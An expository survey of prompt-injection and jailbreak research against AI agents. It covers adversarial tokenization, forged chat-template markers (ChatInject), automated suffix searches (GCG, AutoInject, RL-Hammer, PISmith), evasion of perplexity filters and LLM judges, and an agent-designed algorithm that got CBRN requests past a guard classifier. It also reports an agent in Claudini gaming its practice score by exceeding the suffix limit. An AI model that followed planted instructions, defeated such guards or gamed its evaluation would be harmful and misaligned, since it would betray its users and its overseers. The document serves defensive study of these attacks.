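# Token-sequence exploits against the safeguards of AI agents

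## Tokens, agents and the safeguards under attack

A token-sequence exploit is an input whose particular tokens or wording make a language model act against its safeguards. Tokens are the units the model reads, mostly words and pieces of words, each a numbered entry in a fixed vocabulary. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as an email client or a web browser, reading what they return and then choosing its next step. Some of what it reads comes from people its user doesn't know. An exploit against a chatbot usually results in a harmful answer, while one against an agent can result in an action such as a bank transfer.

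*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) traces the problem to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all arrive in one sequence. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, no matter who wrote it.

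### From text to tokens

A program called the tokenizer turns text into tokens before the model processes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) explains why tokenizers use pieces of words, called subwords. Single characters make sequences very long, and a vocabulary of whole words would be huge and still have no entry for a new word. Subwords are a compromise, with vocabularies of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 entries.

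Byte-pair encoding is the most common way to build such a vocabulary. The builder starts with single characters or bytes, counts which two neighbours occur together most often in a large body of text, adds that pair as a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so it always splits a given string the same way. This split is called the canonical tokenization. Each token's number (its id) then selects one row in a table of learned vectors, and the model works with these vectors rather than with letters.

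The same string can also be split in other ways. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *Adversarial Tokenization* that "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary and spell the same word. A seven-letter word has six places to cut, so it has at most $2^6 = 64$ splits, and a string of $n$ characters has at most $2^{n-1}$. Many of these use pieces that aren't in the vocabulary, but the number of valid splits still grows exponentially with length, and the model sees only one of them in ordinary training.

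Models understand the unusual splits surprisingly well. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its benchmark performance on randomly split text, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. Refusal is less robust to these splits. Geh and colleagues kept the text of harmful requests unchanged and searched for splits that would get an answer. On one set of requests, Llama 3's average score for useful compliance rose from 0.023 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1.

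Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, looked inside models under this attack. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could still tell what a request was about, roughly as well as after random splitting to the same depth. The signal for refusal had faded. This fits the explanation that Geh and colleagues offer: developers do their safety training on canonical splits, so the habit of refusing clings to those splits more tightly than the meaning does. (These were small open-weight models, and an attacker who can only submit text to a hosted service cannot choose the split anyway.)

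Developers reserve some vocabulary entries, called control tokens, to mark structure rather than represent words. One may mark the start of a user's turn, another the end of a message. A control token has an id and a learned vector like any other token, but it also has a written form so that programmers can type it. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the open-weight model Qwen3, the twelve characters of the turn-opening marker can reach the model either as one reserved token or as six ordinary subwords, depending on the server's tokenizer. The text in the logs looks identical in both cases. Roitman advises programmers never to let a tokenizer break up a control token. This advice is sound for markers that the developer's own software inserts, but much less so for the same characters in a stranger's email, because those markers are forged.

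### One stream for every speaker

A short program, the chat template, assembles the sequence that the model receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a typical template, which takes a list of messages, each with a role and some content. For each message, it writes an opening marker, the role's name, the content and a closing marker. After the last message, it opens an assistant turn, which the model fills in until it produces a closing marker. The traditional roles are system, user and assistant. The system message (or system prompt) holds instructions that the user normally never sees. Many templates also add markers for tools.

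In an example adapted from Wallace and colleagues, a developer's system prompt gives an email assistant functions to read, send and forward messages. When the user asks for the latest email, the model writes a call to the reading function. Ordinary software runs the call and returns a message from a stranger, who proposes a meeting at ten and then tells the assistant to forward the entire inbox to their address. The template puts this message between tool markers and appends it to all the earlier text, and the model reads the whole sequence before it writes anything more.

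| Part of the stream | Who writes it | What the stranger controls |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around each message | Chat template | Nothing, though anyone can type look-alikes |
| System prompt and list of functions | Developer | Nothing |
| Request for the latest email | User | Nothing |
| Call to the reading function | Model | Nothing at this stage |
| Field names around the email | Mail tool | Nothing |
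| Subject line and body | Stranger | Everything |

The outside attacker therefore writes only a few lines near the end of the stream. Zhan, Song and colleagues assume the same limit. Their attacker chooses the characters of one tool result but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task or the server's settings. An outsider may control only part of a tool result. In an example from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a patient asks an agent for reviews of a dentist, and the attacker can fill in the text of a review but not the reviewer's name or the rating.

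### What each safeguard inspects

Several safeguards stand between the stranger's lines and a forwarded inbox, and they look at different things.

Trained refusal happens within the model, without a separate checker. Developers train the model until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request, so this safeguard depends on how the model processes the tokens and, above all, on what the request is about. It does little against the stranger's email because forwarding messages is a normal task for an email assistant, and the model should have complied if the user had asked it to forward them.

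The instruction hierarchy deals with exactly this gap, because it ranks instructions by where they come from. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024 with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. OpenAI has since put a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, counting down from the highest rank. Then

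$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranking instruction applies only if the model can obey it without breaking a higher-ranking one. If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the user's request does not apply.

Taken literally, this rule would let the stranger's instruction through, because a response that reads out the latest message and also forwards the inbox breaks nothing the developer or the user said. A second rule has to deny authority to text that arrives through tools, and OpenAI's rules do so. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction that appears during browsing or tool use as one to ignore, and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen it. The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for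 its models' behaviour, also has the model ignore untrusted data by default, according to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This can only be a default, because a user who asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file wants it to act on the file's contents, and a model that ignored all tool text would be useless for such tasks.

The model learns the ranking through training, which makes it more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee that it will. Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write messages that conflicted with higher-ranking instructions, try them on GPT-5-Mini, and revise them based on the results. They then rewarded GPT-5-Mini whenever a small Python program confirmed that it had followed the higher-ranking instruction. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%,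 which still leaves nearly 12% of cases failing. Performance in ordinary conversation declined modestly, with the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

Two other papers describe how the ranking can fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to a lower-ranking request, even when the roles are correctly marked. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) addresses failures in the marking itself. Models learn to trust text by its role label, so if faulty software or a forged marker puts a privileged label on a stranger's words, their training leads them to trust those words.

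A guard classifier is a separate model that labels text or actions as safe or unsafe. It may scan a tool result before the agent processes it, or check the agent's proposed action. In one evaluation in *StepGuard* (2026), the guard runs just before tool execution, where it could in principle stop the forwarding call even after the email has fooled the agent. But the guard is also a language model that takes tokens as input.

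The remaining safeguard, limits on tools, does not depend on judging the text. Ordinary software controls which functions the agent may call, with which arguments, and when a person must approve. If the developer never supplies a forwarding function, the agent cannot forward a message, however the text is worded. In the example, the assistant could still copy the inbox into a new message and send it, so the developer would also have to restrict recipients.

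### Who attacks, and what the attacker can vary

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a phishing email. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in content that the model reads for its user, and the user is typically the victim. Willison (2024), a software developer who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. Usage still varies. Wallace and colleagues call a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection, and the third-party kind "indirect".

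The distinction determines which safeguard applies. A jailbreak usually asks for something objectionable on its face, which trained refusal is meant to block. Many of the planted instructions in InjecAgent, such as unlocking the front door or paying this month's mortgage, are a problem only because they don't come from the user. The two attacks can also be combined, when planted text asks for something the model would refuse from anyone.

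Either kind of attacker can work on the token ids, the characters or the wording. Wolf and colleagues treat the string and its split into tokens as separate interfaces to the model, and a different split changes the ids but not the characters. Someone who runs the model can choose the split directly. The sender of an email cannot, and depends on the server to turn certain characters into useful ids, as can happen with forged markers. To change the characters, an attacker can swap letters for look-alikes, insert invisible characters, or append an adversarial suffix, a string usually found by automated search. The wording is how the instruction is phrased, in text that anyone could read. Changing the wording always changes the characters, and changing the characters nearly always changes the ids, so researchers who vary the text often cannot tell which of the three changes caused the result.

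### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. A bad agent can score zero because it refuses every task or is too clumsy to carry out the attacker's instructions. Researchers therefore also report utility under attack, the share of the user's own tasks that the agent still completes while under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent solves it correctly with no harmful side effects. Suppose the email assistant faces 100 planted messages. It forwards the inbox in 20 cases, answers the user properly and does nothing else in 65, and gives up in 15. Its attack success rate is 20% and its utility under attack is 65%.

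InjecAgent, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, tests how an agent responds to a single tool result that contains a planted instruction. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, and each case starts after the agent has called the user's tool. For 30 of the instructions, such as the one about the front door, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. The other 32 aim to steal data, and they succeed only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker. Against GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, 24% of the attacks succeeded. Adding a fixed, emphatic sentence before each planted instruction raised that rate to 47%, but lowered the rate on Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. These models are long out of date, but the results still show that a phrase that helps an attack on one model can reveal the attack to another.

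AgentDojo runs whole tasks, so it covers much of the agent behavior that InjecAgent's single-step test leaves out. It also records whether the agent completes the user's task, which InjecAgent's success rate does not. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated workplaces (office software, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks. Pairing each user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 security cases. The agent has to choose its own tools, sometimes over many calls, and encounters the planted text only as it works. Short programs then check the state of the simulated workplace to see, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. The researchers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

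In 2024, fewer than 25% of the attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents, and a separate attack detector cut that to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. Most models' utility also fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

AgentDojo remains in wide use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings of user task and attacker goal in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. Its creators intended others to add new attacks to it, because a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks is easy to build and may stop nothing else. For the same reason, they sometimes score several attacks together and count a case as a failure if any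 of them succeeds, which better approximates an attacker who picks the best attack for each target.

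## Attack strings found by automated search

An attacker can use a program to find the right words. The program proposes a string, tries it on a model, keeps whatever works better and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The best-known method dates from 2023 and targeted chatbots. Researchers have since adapted the idea to agents, where the search needs a different kind of feedback.

### GCG and the agreeing opening

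Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves a harmful request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix. A search needs a number to improve, and the verdict that an answer was harmful comes too late and too rarely to guide one. They therefore used the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing and restating the request. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ is an agreeing opening of $H$ tokens, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

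$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

The attack assumes that a model that has started to agree will continue. The target opening has to restate the request because otherwise a suffix could succeed by changing the subject. A model given the suffix "never mind, tell me a joke" will also say "sure". A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because many different answers would satisfy the attacker and each fits only one request.

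Because tokens are discrete, the program can't adjust one slightly, but it can use the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement token would help. At every step, GCG uses these estimates to shortlist replacements for all positions in the suffix, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the one swap with the lowest measured loss. AutoPrompt, an older method, tested replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. Searching all positions worked much better on the open model Vicuna, where GCG produced the exact target text for 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt for 25.

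Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so GCG is a "white-box" method. To attack closed models, Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that worked on many requests and several open models, then tried it on closed ones. It succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's output. All of these models are obsolete, but the ideas of making a model begin its reply by agreeing and of transferring attacks from open models to closed ones shaped most later work.

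### Why agents are a different target

An attacker who wants an agent to send money needs it to call the right function with the right account number and amount, and AgentDojo counts the attack as successful only if it does. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Learning to Inject* that this is why methods built for jailbreaks do poorly on agents. A higher probability that the model agrees doesn't imply a correct tool call, and the only feedback the attacker gets is whether the attack succeeded.

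GCG's loss accepts any target text, so an attacker with the model's weights could use the tool call itself as the target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adapted GCG to 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo and compared it with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the planted text and drops unpromising versions. TAP is a "black-box" method, meaning it needs only the target's responses. It did substantially better than GCG, and the paper attributes this to the instability of GCG's search at reasonable computing budgets. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the planted instruction alone worked in 11.2% of cases, GCG raised this to 23.0% and TAP to 36.6%, according to figures that Chen and colleagues took from Hofer (2025), in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*.

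The two explanations are compatible, and neither means GCG fails on every agent. In *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) used GCG to make strings and hid them in a web page's HTML, where the strings hijacked a browsing agent built on the open model Llama 3.1.

### AutoInject: learning from failed attempts

Chen and colleagues' method, AutoInject, does not use gradients from the target. A small 1.5-billion-parameter language model writes suffixes of at most 30 tokens, and the program appends each one to a fixed text containing the planted instruction. AgentDojo then runs the agent and records what it does. After each batch of eight suffixes, reinforcement learning adjusts the small model to make it more likely to write suffixes like the better ones.

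"Better" here means better than the rest of the batch. If $R_i$ is the reward for suffix $i$, the algorithm learns from

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. Against a well-defended agent, all eight suffixes usually fail. Every $R_i$ then equals the mean, so the algorithm learns nothing and could use up its whole budget this way.

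AutoInject gets around this by ranking the failures. A separate model, usually GPT-4o mini, reads the attacker's goal, the user's task, the best suffix so far and the new suffix. It reasons about which suffix is more likely to work and then picks one. The probability it gives to the new suffix is a score between 0 and 1, which exists even if neither suffix has ever succeeded. The full reward is

$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}},$$

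where $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, $r^{\text{util}}$ whether it completed the user's task, and $r^{\text{pref}}$ is the comparison score. The weights on the first two are 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on the comparison falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the search uses up its budget, so the judge's opinion counts most at the start, when real successes are rare.

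The judge's assessments are guesses, because it can't see inside the target. To test whether they help, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the results on AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs. Against GPT-5 nano, the full method succeeded in 36.6% of cases, compared with 25.0% without the comparison score and 17.4% without either the comparison score or training. Against GPT-4.1 nano, a weak target, sampling suffixes from the untrained model and keeping the best was nearly as effective as the full method, succeeding in 90.5% of cases compared with 97.7%.

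The search runs at most 260 evaluations for each pair of user task and attacker goal, and stops early if the agent completes both. The attacker doesn't need to read the agent's replies, but must be able to tell whether the planted action took place, which is easy if the action was to send them money or email. Knowing whether the user's own task succeeded is a much stronger requirement, which Chen and colleagues consider realistic for an attacker searching in their own environment or a developer testing a product.

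The need for repetition is a bigger obstacle than the need for observation. The search is specific to one user request, so the attacker would have to know that request and get the agent to perform it up to 260 times. An attacker could not do this to a stranger's email assistant. More realistically, they would run the search on their own copy of the system and send the victim the finished string, so the important question is whether the string also works on the victim's system.

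### What AutoInject's scores measure

Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with six handwritten templates supplied with AgentDojo and with a random search that used the same reward and budget. The random search repeatedly replaced 30% of the tokens in its best suffix at random and kept the result if it scored higher.

| Target | Task pairs | Best template | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
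| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 949 | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 949 | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 949 | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 949 | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 949 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 144 | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 32 | 3.1% | Not reported | 21.9% |

AutoInject far outperforms the templates, but it gets up to 260 tries while a template is one fixed text, so random search is the fairer comparison. Random search accounts for most of the gain over the templates on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on GPT-4.1 nano the remaining three points are within the margin of error. The trained model makes a clearer difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 nano.

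How much the suffix adds is also unclear, because the paper describes the fixed text before it in two ways. The main text describes it as AgentDojo's direct instruction, which on its own succeeds in 0.5% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The appendix shows a longer message written as if it came from the user, and a template of that kind succeeds in 23.6% on its own. If the appendix is right, the suffix roughly doubled the success rate.

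Two of the targets had much smaller tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested only on the banking tasks, to save money, and through a service that adds a filter from Amazon, which probably lowered the result. The choice of tasks may have raised it, since banking seems to be the easiest suite to attack. Attacks on GPT-5 nano succeeded 36.6% of the time on banking tasks and 11.5% overall, which implies only about 7% on everything else. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model that its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Attacks on it succeeded in seven of 32 attempts on the hardest tasks (21.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 39%). This shows that the defence can fail on tasks where handwritten attacks almost never succeeded, but the sample is too small to establish how often.

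AutoInject's utility figures are its least trustworthy results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75.0% of the users' tasks when nobody attacked it and 98.5% under AutoInject. Chen and colleagues attribute such rises to the reward, which favored attacks that preserved the user's task. The scoring rule also accounts for much of the rise. It counts a pair of user and attacker tasks as a utility success if any attempt completed both or, where no attack succeeded, if any attempt completed the user's task. An agent does better with many chances at a task than with one. Still, the figures show that an attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task, so the victim may not notice it.

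Most of the targets are small or old. Chen and colleagues also tried the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, but it kept asking for clarification before acting, and AgentDojo has no user to answer. They give no success rate for it. They suggest that asking before sensitive actions may itself be a good defence.

### RL-Hammer and larger targets

A slightly earlier method, RL-Hammer, targeted larger models. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model on a collection of goals from InjecAgent so that it could later rewrite a new goal without a fresh search. They faced the same repeated failures, so they attacked a hard target and an easy one (Llama 3.1 8B) at once and gave partial credit when an attack succeeded against only one of them. Tricks that the attacker learned on the easy model occasionally worked on the hard one, which gave it some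 successes to learn from. They also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the attacking model's original behaviour, because an attacking model doesn't need to stay good at general conversation.

On 100 held-out InjecAgent cases, the resulting attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5. InjecAgent's standard attacks succeeded only 0% to 3% of the time against these models, so testing with those alone would have revealed little of this vulnerability.

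These tests were about as favourable to the attacker as possible, because the agent had only two tools, the one the user needed and the one the attacker wanted. On AgentDojo, where the agent had the full set of tools, RL-Hammer's attacks succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues also measured an upper limit by giving the agent the attacker's instructions as if the user had written them. GPT-4o carried them out in only 63% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 40%. So a good part of the apparent resistance was inability to do the task, and RL-Hammer got most of the way to the upper limit.

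RL-Hammer's strings read like ordinary English. In one training run, the attacking model learned to surround the unchanged goal with polite sentences, and in another it learned to order the agent to drop its original task. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which RL-Hammer took an instruction to transfer \$500 and added assurances that all authorisation was complete. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the plain instruction but obeyed the longer one, while a version of the model with extra security training rejected both.

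Readable strings are harder to filter. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught 85% of GCG's strings and none of RL-Hammer's. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, caught 85% of RL-Hammer's strings. When Wen and colleagues also rewarded the attacker for getting past the judge, the judge caught none, and the attacks still worked on Llama 3.1 8B in 97% of cases.

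Readable suffixes may be more effective as well as harder to detect. Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, evolved jailbreak suffixes for chatbots and found that meaningful ones worked substantially better than meaningless ones. AutoInject's suffixes are mostly nonsense, but they are weak evidence about what works best because its small model started from nonsensical examples in its prompt.

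Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, improved on RL-Hammer's training without using the second target. Their method pushes the attacking model to keep its attempts varied while nearly all of them fail, and gives extra weight to the rare successes. Against GPT-5 nano on AgentDojo, a single attempt succeeded in 24% of cases, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 38%. Adding tasks from a second benchmark to the training raised these figures to 52% and 75%. The evaluation included the office tasks used to train the attacker, so part of its success may come from familiarity with them. Still, GPT-5 nano's defences clearly didn't cap success at the 11.5% that AutoInject reached.

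GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest large targets in these experiments, are both from 2025. Their makers have since released considerably stronger models, so these numbers do not measure today's success rates.

### Does a string work on another model?

Wen and colleagues tried each trained attacker on models it hadn't trained against. The table gives a selection of their success rates on InjecAgent.

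| Attacker trained on | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98% | 56% | 38% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 63% | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 26% | 24% | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 80% | 63% | 18% | 17% | 72% |

Nearly every attacker succeeds against GPT-4o mini, but only one trained on GPT-5 succeeds against GPT-5. Attacks seem to transfer much more readily from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. They don't always transfer within a model family. An attacker trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign scored 99% on the 70-billion version, but one trained on GPT-5 mini scored 0% on GPT-5. These results are discouraging for anyone who can train only on open models and hopes to attack the best closed one.

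AutoInject's transfer results are just as uneven. Chen and colleagues searched for strings on GPT-5 nano, using five pairs of banking tasks, and then reused them unchanged on other models. With one fixed attacker goal and 16 banking requests, the strings succeeded in 45.0% of cases on GPT-4o mini, compared with 22.9% for RL-Hammer, but in less than 8% on GPT-4.1 nano and the two Gemini models. In a second test, with eight task pairs from all four of AgentDojo's workplaces, they succeeded in 55.8% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 1.7% in the first test. The results vary too much with the choice of tasks to support a general success rate. The attacks also disrupted the users' own tasks, of which Gemini completed only 6.7% in the second test, compared with 50.0% without an attack.

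The comparison with RL-Hammer also needs care, because Chen and colleagues gave it 3,900 queries, far more than the 260 they allowed for each AutoInject string but a small fraction of the roughly 99,000 attempts in the original InjecAgent training. RL-Hammer did outperform AutoInject on GPT-5 nano itself, 25.0% to 10.0%, by succeeding on exactly the two banking pairs that resembled its training tasks.

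AutoInject's searches repeatedly produced a family of strings built around an odd spelling of a liturgical word. The most successful of these worked on 70 of 949 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 on GPT-4o mini and only two on GPT-5 nano. Chen and colleagues speculate that formal or religious language is associated with compliance in the training data. They also say the strings may have come from the examples in the small model's prompt, which Claude had written.

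### AI agents that write the search algorithm

People designed the search in all of these methods, whereas *Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to design it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published attack algorithms, their scores, and a program that tested new algorithms with a fixed amount of compute. The agent read the results, wrote a new algorithm and ran it, repeating this about a hundred times without writing any attack strings itself.

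In one experiment, the agent developed algorithms to make three older open models output ten random tokens. Random targets contain no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can improve the score. The researchers then tested the best algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had not been used during development. It succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after extensive automatic tuning. In a separate experiment, the agent developed an algorithm directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open guard classifier. The algorithm got up to 80% of 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm.

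*Claudini*'s 100% and AutoInject's 21.9% on Meta-SecAlign-70B measure very different things. *Claudini* only had to make the model print one fixed word in answer to a simple instruction, while AutoInject had to get an agent to carry out the attacker's task with tools. *Claudini*'s algorithms also use gradients, so an attacker can run them only on a model whose weights they have, whereas AutoInject needs just the outcome of each attack.

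The result still bears on the dispute about GCG. The agent's algorithms minimise the same kind of loss as GCG, the negative log-probability of a chosen text, but succeed far more often than the older algorithms. So at least part of GCG's weakness lay in its search method rather than its objective. The paper does not test whether better search would also produce exact tool calls in a long AgentDojo task.

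Most of the agent's progress came from combining published tricks and tuning them. Its best loss on one model was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. After it ran out of ideas, it also cheated, for instance by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, which improved its practice score but not its score on the held-out test. The researchers regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and want every new defence tested against an automated attack of this kind before it is trusted.

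### Where the string goes

GCG puts its string after the request, and most later work does the same without testing whether that is the best position. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) searched for strings to put before the request as well as after it, using 100 harmful requests and five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Neither position was better overall. On Qwen2.5, strings made for the front succeeded in 60% of cases and strings made for the end in 45%, while on Mistral the rates were 71% and 94%.

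Moving a finished string had a larger effect, mainly when the string was used on a different model. Suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna in 24% of cases when they stayed at the end. The figure rose to 73% when Eddoubi and colleagues counted a success in either position. A second attempt cannot lower the success rate, but 49 points is much more than it would normally add. Strings from the other four models almost never worked on Llama 2 in either position.

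They also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the processing of others. Earlier work had linked successful suffixes to heavy attention on the attack tokens. When the string came before the request, most layers gave more attention to the request, but the jailbreak still worked. A detector that looks for the attention pattern seen with suffixes could therefore miss the same attack when the string comes first.

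These systems were chatbots. Someone attacking an agent can rearrange only their own text, but its order also affects whether the attack succeeds. When the pieces of AutoInject's best recurring string were reordered, the number of successful pairs fell from 70 to 55 on Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose from two to six on GPT-5 nano.

### What a search costs

AutoInject takes about an hour and a half to run its 260 evaluations on one older graphics card, mostly waiting for the target's replies. That is little effort for a single valuable goal. Covering all 949 pairs in AgentDojo could take up to 246,740 runs of the agent, though early successes reduce the number.

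Training an attacker takes more queries at first, but the trained attacker needs fewer for each new goal. RL-Hammer's training made 99,200 attempts on each target model (310 goals, eight attempts at each, and 40 passes through the data). After that, a new goal needs only one rewrite. Yin and colleagues compared the total queries needed to attack 1,700 cases in 13 benchmarks without tools. TAP, which starts afresh on every case, used 82,110. RL-Hammer used 47,000 and PISmith 32,000, including training and ten attempts per case.

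Searching against a hosted model can also get the attacker's account banned, Wen and colleagues warn, because the provider may notice so many hostile requests. A search on an open model avoids this risk and takes a modest amount of computation. *Claudini* allowed $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations for each attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which a processor running at $10^{15}$ operations per second would finish in about 17 minutes.

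## Forged conversation markers in tool results

An attacker who knows an agent's chat template often doesn't need a long search. They can type copies of the template's turn markers into an email, a review or a web page. If the model takes these for real markers, it reads the planted text as a new message from the user or even the developer.

### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged markers help an attacker. Their attacker writes the content of one tool result and sees neither the user's request nor the agent's system prompt. They compared four versions of each attack. The first, in ordinary text, is an emphatic sentence telling the agent to ignore its earlier orders, followed by an instruction. The second puts the same words between forged markers, so that the emphatic sentence looks like a system message and the instruction like a user's request.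 The third and fourth replace the bare instruction with an invented conversation. The third gives the speakers' names in plain text, and the fourth puts forged markers around every turn.

Someone jailbreaking a chatbot can lead it on gradually over many messages, but an attacker who plants text in a tool result gets only one chance. Forged markers let the attacker write both sides of an exchange in advance and fit it all into that one result. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn dialogue for each attacker goal, then checked each one by hand. In one example, the fake user asks what a payment requires, the fake assistant explains that the payment needs the phone's model for a compatibility check, and the user then asks the assistant to send the payment with the phone model included. When the real agent acts, the history it reads shows it already agreeing that the request makes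 sense.

These are the average success rates on six open-weight models:

| Planted text | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Instruction between forged markers | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Dialogue in plain text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Dialogue between forged markers | 39.0% | 52.3% |

On InjecAgent, the plain dialogue succeeded less often than the bare instruction, but the same dialogue became the strongest version when forged markers made it look like real conversation history. Persuasion alone therefore doesn't explain the attack's strength there. Lengthening the dialogue hardly changed the success rate.

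Individual models varied widely around these averages. On AgentDojo, forged markers around a bare instruction raised the rate from 17.5% to 54.8% on Qwen3-235B and from 0.3% to 51.4% on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% on Llama 4 Maverick. On InjecAgent, by contrast, Llama 4 was the easiest target at 79.4% and gpt-oss the hardest at 14.2%. The invented dialogue raised Qwen3's rate to 80.5% on AgentDojo but lowered Kimi K2's from 29.3% to 13.9%. Forged markers barely changed Grok-2's rate on InjecAgent (16.5% to 17.7%). Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template gives an attacker little to forge because it separates speakers only lightly. That can't fully explain the result, because the same markers tripled the model's rate on AgentDojo.

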